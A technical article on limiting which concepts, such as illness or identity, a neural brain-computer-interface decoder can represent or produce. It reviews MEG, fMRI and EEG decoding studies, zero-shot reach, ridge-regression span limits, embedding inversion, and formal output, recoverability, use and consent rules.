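# Constraining which concepts a neural decoder may use

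## How a neural decoder works and where concepts enter it

A neural decoder is a learned model that predicts what a person perceives, says or intends from recorded brain activity. Most brain-computer interfaces are built around one. These systems measure brain activity and convert it, nearly in real time, into outputs such as a moving cursor, a robotic grip or a sentence on a screen. Older decoders pick an answer from a short list, while many newer ones generate free text or images. The newer ones translate the brain signal into the internal vectors of a large model trained on huge collections of text or images, so they can express far more than was covered by the brain recordings they were trained on.

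A decoder with that breadth can reveal more than its user wants. Someone who cannot speak may want a device that voices her sentences without disclosing an illness. A laboratory may have promised its volunteers to decode the pictures they looked at and nothing about who they are. Illness and subject identity are concepts, meaning properties or categories that a representation may carry. A representation-level constraint limits what the decoder may carry in its internal vectors or use from them, whereas a filter acts on the finished output. There is no standard way to impose such a constraint on an open-vocabulary decoder, and most candidate techniques come from research on language and image models.

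### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the magnetic change that occurs when active neurons draw in oxygenated blood. It locates activity precisely, but the signal lags by several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electric fields through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks activity to the millisecond, but the skull blurs the fields. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same neural currents. The skull and scalp hardly distort these fields, so MEG locates the currents better than EEG does, but it needs an expensive machine in a shielded room. Implanted electrodes avoid the skull. Surgeons lay them on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, ECoG), place them deep inside it (stereo-EEG, SEEG), or insert arrays of microelectrodes fine enough to record single neurons. The table draws on the reviews by Zhang,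 Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, and by Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-computer interface*.

| Recording | What it measures | Spatial detail | Timing | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | Millimetres | Seconds | No |
| EEG | Electric fields at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | No |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Below a centimetre at best | Milliseconds | No |
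| ECoG, SEEG | Electric potentials on or in the brain | Millimetres | Below a millisecond | Yes |
| Microelectrode arrays | Firing of single neurons or small groups | Single neurons | Individual spikes | Yes |

Implants have a signal-to-noise ratio roughly 100 times that of scalp EEG, according to Jain and colleagues. Implanted speech decoders have reached word error rates below 5% in paralysed patients, according to *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026). For MEG, *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 39% across nine people who typed sentences for 10 hours each. The tasks differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, when the signal is weaker, the rest of the system has to supply more of the output, which matters for anyone trying to control which concepts appear.

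### Choosing from a fixed list

Jain and colleagues describe a conventional pipeline that cleans the signal, extracts a few stable features, passes them to a classifier and translates the result into a command. The word benchmark in *LibriBrain100* works on the same principle with a modern network. The input is a matrix X with one row for each of 306 MEG sensors and one column for each moment, and the output is one word y from a fixed vocabulary V of 50 words. The benchmark counts a trial as correct if the right word is among the ten most probable, so random guessing scores 0.2.

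The output of such a classifier is easy to control because it can only produce words on its list. If "malaria" is removed from the list, the classifier can no longer produce it, though the layers before the final choice may still carry related information. The list also limits what the classifier can express. In *Assembling the Mind's Mosaic*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that discrete labels fit badly with meanings that shade into one another, and that a single label cannot represent even a plain sentence such as "I eat apples every day". Their system, BrainMosaic, predicts several vectors at once from EEG or SEEG, one for each unit of meaning. It then looks up the nearest words in an open space, and a language model builds a sentence from them.

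### What a concept is in a vector space

An open space of this kind is an embedding space: the vector space in which a pretrained model places texts or images so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A toy space with three coordinates and invented numbers can show how a vector space represents a concept.

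| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| The sailor has a fever | (2, 1, 2) |
| The sailor has a ticket | (2, 1, 0) |
| The clerk has a fever | (1, 2, 2) |
| The clerk has a ticket | (1, 2, 0) |

The two fever sentences have a cosine of 8/9, or about 0.89. The two sailor sentences have a cosine of about 0.75, so in this space sharing the fever makes sentences more similar than sharing the sailor does. Subtracting the "ticket" vector from the "fever" vector gives (0, 0, 2) for each person, so the direction v = (0, 0, 1) represents illness here. The dot product of a sentence's vector with v measures how strongly the sentence expresses illness, and it is 2 for the fever sentences and 0 for the others. A new sentence about a cook with malaria would presumably also score high on v, even though it wasn't used to find v.

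Real spaces have hundreds or thousands of unnamed coordinates. A concept's direction usually combines many of them, and a concept may need several directions, which together are called a concept subspace.

A decoder needs only a workable map from brain activity to the vectors, whether or not the brain itself stores concepts this way. In *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026) start from a theory that it does, and they show that the map can be simple. With fMRI from people looking at photographs, they used only matrix multiplications to turn 15,724 measurements into a vector in the 512-dimensional space of CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions together. The predicted vector was nearest to the correct picture, out of about 980, in 24.3% of trials, compared with 0.1% by chance. A non-linear network did worse, at 20.9%, and the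 linear map also beat it for stories and music. They limit their conclusion to heavily averaged fMRI data, and MEG decoders use deeper networks.

### One recording, from sensor to sentence

*The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) presents Brain2Semantics2Text, a decoder built at Oxford that turns brain activity into free text through a single vector per sentence. It uses recordings from *LibriBrain* (2025), in which one volunteer listened to audiobooks in an MEG scanner. The recordings used cover over 62 hours of Sherlock Holmes, or about 41,000 sentences. The method therefore decodes speech that the volunteer heard, not private thought.

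During a four-second sentence, each of the 306 sensors records a value every four milliseconds, which produces a matrix of 306 by 1,000 numbers. An encoder compresses this matrix into one vector of fixed length. It first assigns relative weights to the sensors, then runs convolutions that capture patterns over short and long stretches of time, and then applies an attention layer and averages over the duration of the sentence.

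The second step is to train the network so that this vector falls in the right place in a pretrained embedding space. The target is the embedding of the sentence the volunteer was hearing. One part of the loss, the contrastive term, is lower when a predicted vector matches its own sentence better than it matches the other sentences in the batch. Landau and colleagues found that with little data, the network learns to do this matching without learning the geometry of the space. They added terms that penalise the distance and the angle between prediction and target, and others that prevent the predictions from collapsing onto a few values.

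A generator then turns the vector back into text. It uses the same procedure as Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). One model guesses a sentence from the vector. The embedding model embeds the guess, and a second model compares the result with the target vector and writes a corrected sentence. The cycle repeats, and each round brings the text's embedding closer to the target.

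The output is loosely related to what the volunteer heard. For example, "That will do" came out as "Yes! That's cool". The brain signal contributes slightly to the output. On BERTScore, which compares the contextual meaning of the words in two texts, the system scored 0.830, while a control with noise in place of brain data scored 0.819, so most of the score does not depend on brain data. The gain over noise was larger for cosine similarity in the embedding space, at 6.0 points, but the training optimised something close to this measure.

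### Three places where a concept can enter

The brain signal is the obvious place where concepts enter the decoder. It carries the response to the sentence along with much unwanted information, such as duration. Longer sentences give longer recordings, so a network can learn sentence length and use it as a shortcut to the target. Landau and colleagues designed the averaging step partly to keep out information about length.

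Concepts also enter through the embedding space. Before training, Landau and colleagues compared three spaces on how well text survives a round trip through them, how well the reconstruction tolerates small errors in the vector, how many dimensions the space effectively uses, and how strongly its main directions correlate with sentence length. The correlation with length was 0.819 in SONAR and 0.432 in ADA, a 1,536-dimensional space from OpenAI. They chose ADA, although SONAR preserved the text better. Length is a trivial concept, but the comparison shows that choosing an embedding space also means choosing the concepts that come with it. None of the practical options had fully open training data, so outsiders could not check what the data contained.

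The space also holds concepts that Conan Doyle never wrote about. A decoder might in principle predict an untrained concept, one with no examples in its brain recordings, but how often it does so has to be measured. There is some reason to doubt that it happens often here, because Landau and colleagues observed that the structure their model learned was heavily biased towards the training corpus.

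The generator is the last stage, and it has its own prior from training on text, so it adds likely words regardless of what the brain signal contained. For example, the output for a sentence about a sentinel on a rock included a cliff "near Melbourne", and the output for a chapter heading from *A Study in Scarlet* included a publisher, "William H. Hardy". Neither name was in the audio. The generator may have invented them, or the predicted vector may have been inaccurate and fallen in a region where such names are common. We can't tell which from the output sentence alone.

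A decoder can be designed so that its generator contributes less to the output. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) starts from an uninformative placeholder, uses a language model to propose word changes, and keeps the versions whose features best match those decoded from fMRI. When Horikawa trained the decoder on captions with scrambled word order, the output also became incoherent, which suggests that the sentence structure came largely from the decoded features. BrainMosaic constrains its language model less, giving it candidate words and letting it write the sentence.

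These entry points need different measures. Leaving every sentence about illness out of the recordings doesn't keep the concept from entering through the embedding space or the generator. Changing the vector just before it reaches the generator affects concepts that came from the brain or through the embedding space, but not those the generator adds.

### Filtering the output and constraining the vector

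A neural decoder can be written as two functions: f turns the recording x into a vector e, and g turns e into text. An output filter h acts on the text, giving h(g(f(x))). A representation-level constraint T acts on e before g does, giving g(T(f(x))).

Suppose the toy decoder arrives at (2, 1, 2) and writes "The sailor has a fever", and a filter deletes the word "fever". The vector is still (2, 1, 2), and its dot product with v is still 2. It therefore still encodes the illness when someone stores it, searches with it or passes it to another generator. That generator might write that the sailor is burning up, which a list of forbidden words would let through.

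Studies of ordinary text embeddings indicate how much text can be recovered from a stored vector. Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of passages of up to 32 tokens word for word from OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings. With another embedding model, they recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from clinical notes. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) reconstructed 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly from a newer OpenAI model's embeddings. They caution that repetitive phrasing may have helped.

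Those vectors were computed directly from text. A vector predicted from MEG is much noisier, so the exact wording probably can't be recovered from it, though the topic may be. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to embeddings as a defence, reconstruction fell to 13% of its original score, while document search, which depends on meaning, lost only about 2%. Preventing word-for-word reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a concept such as illness has been removed from the vector.

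A simple constraint in the toy space sets the third coordinate to zero before the generator receives the vector. This changes (2, 1, 2) to (2, 1, 0), which removes the illness. But (2, 1, 0) is also the vector of "The sailor has a ticket", so the generator will fluently report something false. The generator could also still mention a fever that isn't in the vector, which an output filter might catch. Filters also take little compute and need no access to the model's internals. There is a good case for using both the constraint and a filter, although the filter doesn't limit what the decoder represents.

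### Two meanings of "representation alignment"

In most neuroscience papers that use the term, aligning representations means making two systems' representations similar. Zhang and colleagues use "model–brain alignment" for predicting brain responses from a language model's internal states. Ciferri and colleagues align fMRI activity with the embedding of the stimulus. *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) extends the term to brain representations that researchers can match from one person to another. In all this work, success means agreement, such as a high cosine similarity, a correct match or an accurate prediction.

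The other meaning of alignment is making one system's representation obey a rule, for instance that it must not carry information about illness, or that it may carry only certain named things. Constraining a decoder's concepts is alignment in this sense. Cammarota, Ferrante and Toschi come close to it in *Bridging Brains and Concepts* with an fMRI image decoder. They insert a layer of 214 yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether it contains a person, so that the representation has to take a form people can read. They did this to make the decoder interpretable, not to prohibit concepts.

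Improving a decoder can conflict with limiting the concepts it uses. Brain2Semantics2Text improves as its predicted vectors become more similar to ADA's, which encode illness, names and sentence length, among other things. A decoder that matched ADA's space perfectly would reproduce all its concepts, including unwanted ones.

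## Finding out which untrained concepts a decoder can reach

Limiting which concepts a decoder uses requires knowing which concepts it can produce, and these can include concepts it was never trained on. A decoder trained without any recordings of people looking at a zebra may still predict a vector close to "zebra". Researchers call this zero-shot decoding and usually count it as a success, but it also means that deleting the zebra recordings may not keep the decoder from producing the concept. Results in published tests range from clear success to complete failure. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the options the decoder had to choose between and in how varied its training material was.

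### Words with no training examples

*Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) introduced the semantic output code classifier, which can predict labels missing from its training set. The classifier predicts semantic properties from a recording, then matches them to a label in a separate knowledge base. The knowledge base lists the properties of every label, including labels without recordings. In an invented example, a recording that the classifier reads as "edible", "crunchy" and "grows underground" would match "carrot", provided that it had learned those three properties from other words. Palatucci and colleagues derived conditions under which such a classifier predicts new labels accurately. In tests on fMRI from people thinking about words, the classifier could often predict a word without any training examples for it.

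A modern decoder uses an embedding space in place of a knowledge base, which makes it harder to see which concepts the decoder can reach. Anyone can read a knowledge base's entries to find out which words might come out, but an embedding space has no such list, since it has a position for practically any sentence.

Fifteen years later, *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2024) tested a decoder on untrained words, using EEG and MEG. The team combined seven public datasets with two of their own, for a total of 772 hours of recordings of people reading or hearing almost five million words in English, French or Dutch. A convolutional network processes the three seconds of signal after each word's onset, and a transformer then combines the network's outputs across the sentence. For each word, the decoder produces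 a vector of 1,024 numbers, which it is trained to make similar to the word's embedding in the language model T5. It then picks the vocabulary entry whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that vector.

The main score was how often the right word was among the decoder's top ten choices from the 250 most frequent words, with every word counting equally. Guessing gives 4%. A linear baseline reached only about 6% on the best datasets, while the full network did much better. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the network's first choice was right 20% of the time. For words that never occurred in training, accuracy was above chance (p < 0.005) but lower than for trained words. D'Ascoli and colleagues explain this gap by saying that words missing from the training set tend to be rare in the language, and that rare words are hard to decode anyway. Accuracy on trained words also rose with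 the number of times they occurred in training.

This is evidence that the decoder generalises, but weaker evidence that it can reach untrained concepts. The training and test data were split by sentence, so the untrained words are those that happened to occur only in test sentences. The training data may lack "vessel" but include "ship" and "boat". The decoder also picks up properties unrelated to meaning. In almost all datasets, when its first choice was wrong, that word had the same length and part of speech as the right one more often than chance. In the French reading data, the decoder tended to replace long words with other long words of unrelated meaning. A decoder could therefore beat chance on an untrained word partly by getting its length right.

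### Leaving out a whole category

A stricter test leaves everything in a category out of training. In *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) ran this test on CorText, a decoder that feeds fMRI into a language model and lets the user ask questions about the recording. CorText divides the cortex into 100 regions, and a small network for each region turns its activity into a vector in the input space of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. These vectors go in front of a written question, and Llama writes the answer. Training mostly adjusts the small networks, then in a short second phase also changes Llama slightly.

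The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which each participant viewed thousands of captioned photographs in an fMRI scanner. For one participant, Bosch and colleagues trained three further versions of CorText, each without any of the trials whose captions mentioned a particular category: zebras, surfing or airplanes. They then tested each version in two ways on recordings of its missing category.

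In the free test, Bosch and colleagues asked the model for a caption. They didn't expect it to name the missing category, since that word was absent from training. The version trained without zebras typically described a zebra as a horse or a giraffe, but often got the surroundings right, such as a savanna. When they plotted the captions in CLIP space, these also lay close to the human captions for the missing category. In the forced-choice test, they asked what was in the image and told the model to answer with "zebra", "airplane" or "surfer", so guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

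| Category left out | Correct choices | Answers outside the three options |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 100% | 8.3% |
| Surfer | 100% | 11.1% |
| Airplane | 58.3% | 5.6% |

The shares of correct choices for zebra and surfer count only the trials in which the model chose one of the options. The forced choice shows that, even after the zebra trials were deleted, the vectors still carried enough information to pick out a zebra when the question supplied the word. The captions alone could wrongly suggest that the deletion had removed zebras from the decoder.

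Choosing correctly may take little information. The zebra is the only animal among the three options, so a decoder that detects nothing finer than "four-legged animal" would score perfectly. Bosch and colleagues considered a different shortcut, in which the model picks whichever option is least familiar. They trained another version with all three categories missing and report that it also performed well. That addresses the familiarity shortcut, but an animal, a vehicle and a water sport are still easy to tell apart. Choosing between a zebra, a horse and a giraffe would have been a harder and more informative test.

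The setup also has a small leak. The last layer of each region's network is fixed and shared by all versions of CorText. It is built from the 921 directions with the most variance in the Llama word embeddings of that participant's training captions. The words for zebras, surfing and airplanes therefore seem to have helped define the space into which the hold-out versions map. The effect is probably slight, because 921 directions cover a great deal of ordinary vocabulary, but a strict hold-out test would recompute the layer without the captions about those concepts.

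### Why another test on the same dataset failed

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result from the same dataset. It examines two methods that reconstruct the picture a person saw, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both predict CLIP features from fMRI and pass them to a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. A plot of the captions' CLIP features showed only about 40 clusters, each described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", even though the dataset has around 30,000 brain samples per person. Test pictures fell into the same clusters as training pictures.

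They then held out one cluster at a time, removing its training samples and refitting the map from fMRI to CLIP. They compared every prediction with the average vector of each of the 40 clusters. Guessing would find the right cluster 2.5% of the time, but the map's accuracy was often 0%. A control trained on the same number of samples, with the cluster still included, did far better for every cluster. Scores below chance mean that the predictions moved systematically into clusters the decoder had seen in training.

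On a more common measure, the same predictions looked respectable. Pairwise identification asks whether a prediction is closer to the true picture than to one other test picture, so guessing gives 50%, and the hold-out predictions often exceeded that. Shirakawa and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose the test set has k equally large categories. The decoder can't tell pictures of the same category apart, and it is right with probability q when the two pictures come from different categories. The expected accuracy is then

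Acc = (1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

With two categories and q = 1, this gives 75%, even though the decoder can only tell the two categories apart. If it decodes a zebra as a horse, the output will still match the zebra better than an airplane. A decoder can therefore score above chance on pairwise comparisons without being able to reach an untrained concept.

The two hold-out studies agree more than they seem to. CorText's free caption for a zebra was "horse" or "giraffe", which is the same error as a prediction that lands in a neighbouring trained cluster. In both cases the untrained category competed with every trained one and lost. In CorText's forced choice, it competed with only two categories, neither of them similar to it.

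The same point may explain a result from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Joint fMRI Decoding and Encoding with Latent Embedding Alignment*. They compressed the fMRI signal into a code and used ridge regression, a standard linear method, to map the code into CLIP's space. They trained on 1,200 pictures from 150 categories and tested on 50 other categories. Averaged over five people, the top choice was right 13.6% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among 50. If the candidates were only the untrained categories, as the setup suggests, the decoder couldn't wrongly choose a trained one. Qian and colleagues also adapted the fMRI encoder to the test recordings, without the matching pictures. They describe this as common practice, but it means the brain responses to the untrained categories weren't entirely new to the system.

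Reconstructed pictures are poor evidence for or against a decoder's ability to reach an untrained concept, because the generator also shapes them. Shirakawa and colleagues ran the two methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from different categories than its training pictures. The output still looked realistic but matched the pictures much less well. The methods turned even plain geometric shapes into realistic scenes. The researchers also shuffled the test recordings to remove any information about the pictures, generated five images from each, and kept the one most similar to the picture the person had seen. The shuffled data gave convincing results under this selection rule, which comes from the original StableDiffusionReconstruction study. A zebra in the output can therefore come from the generative prior and the selection rule.

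### The reach of a linear decoder

A short calculation shows which vectors one common type of decoder can produce. Shirakawa and colleagues gave the argument, and *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) developed it further.

Take n training trials. Trial i has a recording x_i and a target embedding y_i. Stack the recordings as the rows of a matrix X and the targets as the rows of a matrix Y. Ridge regression looks for the weight matrix W that minimises

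Σ ‖y_i − Wᵀx_i‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, with a strength λ that is the same for all coordinates of the output. The minimum has an exact formula:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

For a new recording x, the prediction is Wᵀx, which is

ŷ = Yᵀ X (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ x

Everything to the right of Yᵀ works out to a list of n numbers. Call it m. Then

ŷ = Yᵀm = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_n y_n

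The prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the new recording affects only the weights. The output therefore stays within the span of the targets (the set of all their weighted sums), whatever the person looks at. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this holds for any recording method, participant or task, because the span depends only on the targets. Shirakawa and colleagues named the problem "output dimension collapse" when the span covers only a small part of the embedding space.

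A toy space with invented numbers shows what this means for a deleted concept. There are two training targets:

| Concept | Vector | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Stripes | (0, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Zebra | (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) | No |
| Passport | (0, 0, 1) | No |

Weighted sums of horse and stripes have the form (a, b, 0). The one closest to zebra is (0.7, 0.7, 0), which is zebra's projection onto the span. Zebra's squared length is 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.0196 = 0.9996, and the projection's is 0.98, about 98% of that. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.99, so a nearest-word lookup would return "zebra". The projection of passport is (0, 0, 0), so no recording can make this decoder predict a vector that points even slightly towards passport, although a generator could still write the word without a prediction that points towards it.

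If the training set includes zebra photographs, the span is the whole three-dimensional space. Without them, it shrinks to the plane spanned by horse and stripes, and the zebra vector loses 2% of its squared length, so deleting the photographs hardly changes what the decoder can express about zebras. In a real training set of thousands of pictures, other animals and savannas would probably supply most of that 2%.

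To put zebra properly out of reach, we would have to delete stripes as well. The span would then contain only multiples of horse, and zebra would keep 49% of its squared length. The decoder would label zebras as horses, but it could also no longer describe the stripes on shirts and awnings. Deletion reliably removes a concept only if it also removes the concept's components.

### Reachable concepts that the decoder still misses

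The decoder could produce any vector inside the span, but whether it does depends on the weights, which come from noisy brain data. Suppose the toy decoder has two measurements, one for horses and one for stripes, the training recordings were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 0.25. The weights m are then 0.8 times the new recording. If a zebra evokes the recording (0.9, 0.8), the prediction is (0.72, 0.64, 0), whose cosine is 0.99 with zebra and 0.75 with horse. If the response to stripes is weak and the recording is (1, 0.2), the prediction is (0.8, 0.16, 0), whose cosine is 0.82 with zebra and 0.98 with horse. The output is then "horse", as in CorText's captions, although zebra is still reachable.

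Otsuka and colleagues split the prediction error accordingly. If p is the projection of the true vector y onto the span, then

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − p‖² + ‖p − y‖²

Better brain data can reduce the first term, but the second depends only on the training targets, so it remains even with a perfect recording. They measured both terms on Deeprecon, using 1,200 training pictures and ridge regression to predict the features of an image-recognition network. The second term made up 70% of the error for natural pictures from new categories and 40% for artificial shapes. It grew when they cut the training set to 600, 300 and 150 pictures, and it stayed large when the training and test pictures shared categories. A small training set is therefore enough to cause the collapse, even without the clustering that Shirakawa and colleagues found.

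Those features have about a million coordinates, and there were only 1,200 training pictures, so most of the space had to lie outside their span. Many text decoders use far smaller embedding spaces. Brain2Semantics2Text uses about 41,000 sentences, and its ADA embeddings have 1,536 dimensions. If the sentences are reasonably varied, their embeddings probably span the entire space. A ridge decoder trained on them could then in principle reach every concept, including passport, and the calculation would exclude nothing.

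In such cases, the size of the weights is a better guide than the span to which concepts the decoder can reach. With horse, stripes and zebra all in training, the toy decoder can form passport exactly, but only as 7.1 × zebra − 5 × horse − 5 × stripes. The penalty λ discourages weights that large, and any noise in them would swamp the result. A concept that needs such weights is probably out of reach in practice, even though it lies in the span. This is a reason to be cautious about judging reachability from the span alone. But needing large weights doesn't guarantee that the decoder can't use a concept, so it isn't enough to enforce a prohibition.

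Simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues show when a decoder can reach untrained concepts in practice. They generated clusters of artificial feature vectors, derived artificial brain data from them, trained a ridge regression decoder, and tested it on a cluster left out of training. With few training clusters, the decoder identified the new cluster in 0% of cases. As the number of clusters rose, it came to identify the new one as well as the old ones. The total amount of training data was large and fixed, so the gain came from variety. The number of clusters needed to identify the new one more than 50% of the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas filling every region of the space would have taken exponentially more clusters. Training data therefore only has to vary along each dimension that matters, and the decoder can then combine them.

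In an early success, Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 squares from fMRI, using separate decoders for the contrast at each location. Training on 400 random patterns was enough to reconstruct arbitrary ones, including letters and crosses, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The training set didn't need to include letters because random patterns already vary at every location.

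The varied training data that makes a decoder useful also lets it express concepts that nobody recorded, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prohibit a concept. A decoder that fails on untrained concepts because its training data was narrow may start to succeed when its developers add recordings on unrelated subjects.

### Decoders that are not confined to the span

The argument depends on how the decoder computes its output. Otsuka and colleagues show that it also holds for kernel regression and partial least squares, which are related to ridge regression. If the decoder subtracts the average target before fitting and adds it back afterwards, each prediction is the average plus a weighted sum of the targets' deviations from it, so the calculation has to use the centred vectors.

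The argument fails if the regression uses a separate penalty for each output coordinate, because each coordinate then has its own weights m and the prediction as a whole need not be a weighted sum of the targets. The linear baseline in the 723-participant study used separate penalties, so its predictions aren't confined to the span. Such a regression still couldn't reach passport in the toy space, because passport's coordinate is zero in both training targets and the regression would predict zero there. This depends on the concept having a coordinate to itself, which is rare in real embedding spaces.

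Sparse regression chooses a separate set of brain measurements for each coordinate, and its predictions can also leave the span. In Otsuka and colleagues' theory, this brings large gains if each coordinate depends on few measurements and the noise is moderate. On real fMRI data, the gain was modest for the image-recognition network's features and absent for CLIP's.

Non-linear decoders have no comparable formula. Very wide networks can behave like kernel regression during training, in which case the limit would apply to them too. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest that flexible networks may be more prone to collapse because they fit the training data more closely. Neither observation proves that a particular network can't reach a particular concept. CorText's region networks can only output vectors within their 921 fixed directions, but Llama processes these vectors non-linearly, so we can't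 use the limit on its input to list the outputs it can't produce.

### A procedure for testing reach

No standard protocol exists for this. The following one combines the useful parts of the hold-out studies and avoids the weaknesses described above.

1. Compute the concept's reach from embeddings alone. Collect the training targets that would remain after the deletion, scale them as the decoder does, and project the embeddings of several sentences or pictures about the concept onto their span. The projection of a vector y is Yᵀ(YYᵀ)⁺Y y, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The share of squared length that survives is 98% for zebra in the toy example and 0% for passport. The calculation needs no brain data, so a laboratory can run it before it books the scanner. For a decoder of the ridge type, a share near zero means that the map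 can't reach the concept. For other decoders the share is only a rough guide.

2. Delete the category everywhere. A search for caption words misses a zebra that no caption mentions, so someone should look at the pictures or sentences too. Every component that learned from the deleted material needs fitting again, including the scaling and any fixed projection. The recordings set aside for the test should stay out of encoder training as well.

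3. Retrain the decoder, and train a second one from which an equal number of random examples is missing. A drop in the first decoder could otherwise come from the smaller training set.

4. Ask for free output on the held-out recordings. Count the category's name, its synonyms and descriptions such as "a striped horse", and note which trained categories appear instead. Run the same test with shuffled recordings to see how often the generator produces the concept without help from the brain. Keep the first output for each recording, not the best of five.

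5. Give the decoder a forced choice between close neighbours, for instance zebra, horse and giraffe. If some of the options were in training and others weren't, repeat the test on a version that had none of them. Report the answers that fall outside the options, since they can hide failures. A decoder without a language model can take the same test: compare its predicted vector with the embedding of each option.

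6. Compare the results with chance, and report how many trials there were. A score of 58.3% may stand for 7 correct answers out of 12 or for 70 out of 120. Someone guessing among three options gets 7 or more out of 12 about 7% of the time, and practically never gets 70 out of 120. CorText's whole test set had 515 pictures, so each of its three categories can have supplied only a small part of them. Several categories and several people make the result more trustworthy than one of each.

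When the purpose is to prohibit a concept, the relevant test is the one on which the decoder scores highest. A decoder that never writes "zebra" in a caption but picks it correctly from a list of similar animals still carries the information, and anyone who obtains its vectors can ask about zebras by name.

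## Stating what the decoder must not use

Suppose a clinic tells its engineers that a speech decoder "may not use illness". The engineers could filter words for illness out of the text, remove illness from the vectors until nobody can detect it, make the generator ignore illness, or ask the patient for permission. These requirements differ, and a decoder can meet one while breaking another. The instruction also leaves open whether "illness" means the patient's own disease or the topic of her sentence. Until someone settles both points, the engineers can't enforce or test the rule.

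### Four meanings of one rule

As before, f turns a recording x into a vector e, the constraint T changes e, and the generator g writes text from the result. Let c be 1 if the recording involves illness and 0 if it doesn't.

The output rule concerns only the finished text. It needs a judge J, human or automatic, that returns 1 for any text that expresses illness:

P( J(g(T(f(x)))) = 1 ) ≤ ε

Here ε is the failure rate that the clinic will tolerate, and "never" means ε = 0.

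The recoverability rule concerns the vector. A concept is recoverable if some classifier can predict it from the representation, whether or not the decoder uses it. Researchers test this with a probe, which is a classifier trained on internal vectors. If p is the share of recordings that involve illness, the rule requires, for every vector that occurs,

P( c = 1 | T(f(x)) ) = p

The requirement is that seeing the vector doesn't change the odds of illness. Probe accuracy is a weaker check. If 1% of recordings involve an illness, a vector may raise its probability to 40%, and a probe trained for accuracy will still predict "no". A test also covers only the probes that someone tried, and the best-known formal guarantees hold only for linear probes.

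A concept is used if changing it inside the representation changes the output. The use rule forbids this:

g(T(e)) = g(T(e′)) whenever e and e′ differ only in illness

In the toy space with the sailor and the clerk, e′ is e plus or minus a multiple of the illness direction v. If the generator picks its words at random, the probabilities on the two sides need to match, but the words can differ.

The consent rule adds a binary variable k, which is 1 if the person has agreed to the use of this concept for this purpose at this time, and 0 otherwise. When k is 0, one of the other three rules has to hold, and a consent rule is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

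Four toy decoders show how the first three rules differ, assuming the four sentences about the sailor and the clerk are equally frequent.

| Toy decoder | Output rule | Recoverability rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter deletes "fever" from the finished sentence | Satisfied | Broken | Broken |
| The generator ignores the third coordinate and never mentions illness | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
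| The constraint sets the third coordinate to zero, but the generator writes "fever" in every sentence about a sailor | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| A code mixes illness with occupation | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |

The filter breaks the use rule because the fever sentence comes out as "The sailor has a", while the ticket sentence comes out whole.

The decoder in the last row replaces the vector with a single letter. It writes A for a sailor with a fever or a clerk with a ticket, and B for a clerk with a fever or a sailor with a ticket. The generator turns A into "Yes" and B into "No". Half of the As involve a fever, so the letter alone gives no information about illness. Yet changing the sailor's fever to a ticket changes A to B and reverses the answer. Anyone who knows from another source that the sentence was about a sailor can also tell from the letter whether the sailor had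 a fever. A constraint can therefore pass every probe of the vector and still fail when someone combines the vector with other information.

A rule about consent differs from rules about what the decoder recovers, uses or voices. If a patient asks the device to tell her doctor about a fever, the decoder recovers, uses and voices that concept with her consent. A device that keeps "fever" out of the text but sends an illness score to an insurer without the patient's consent satisfies the output rule but breaks the consent rule.

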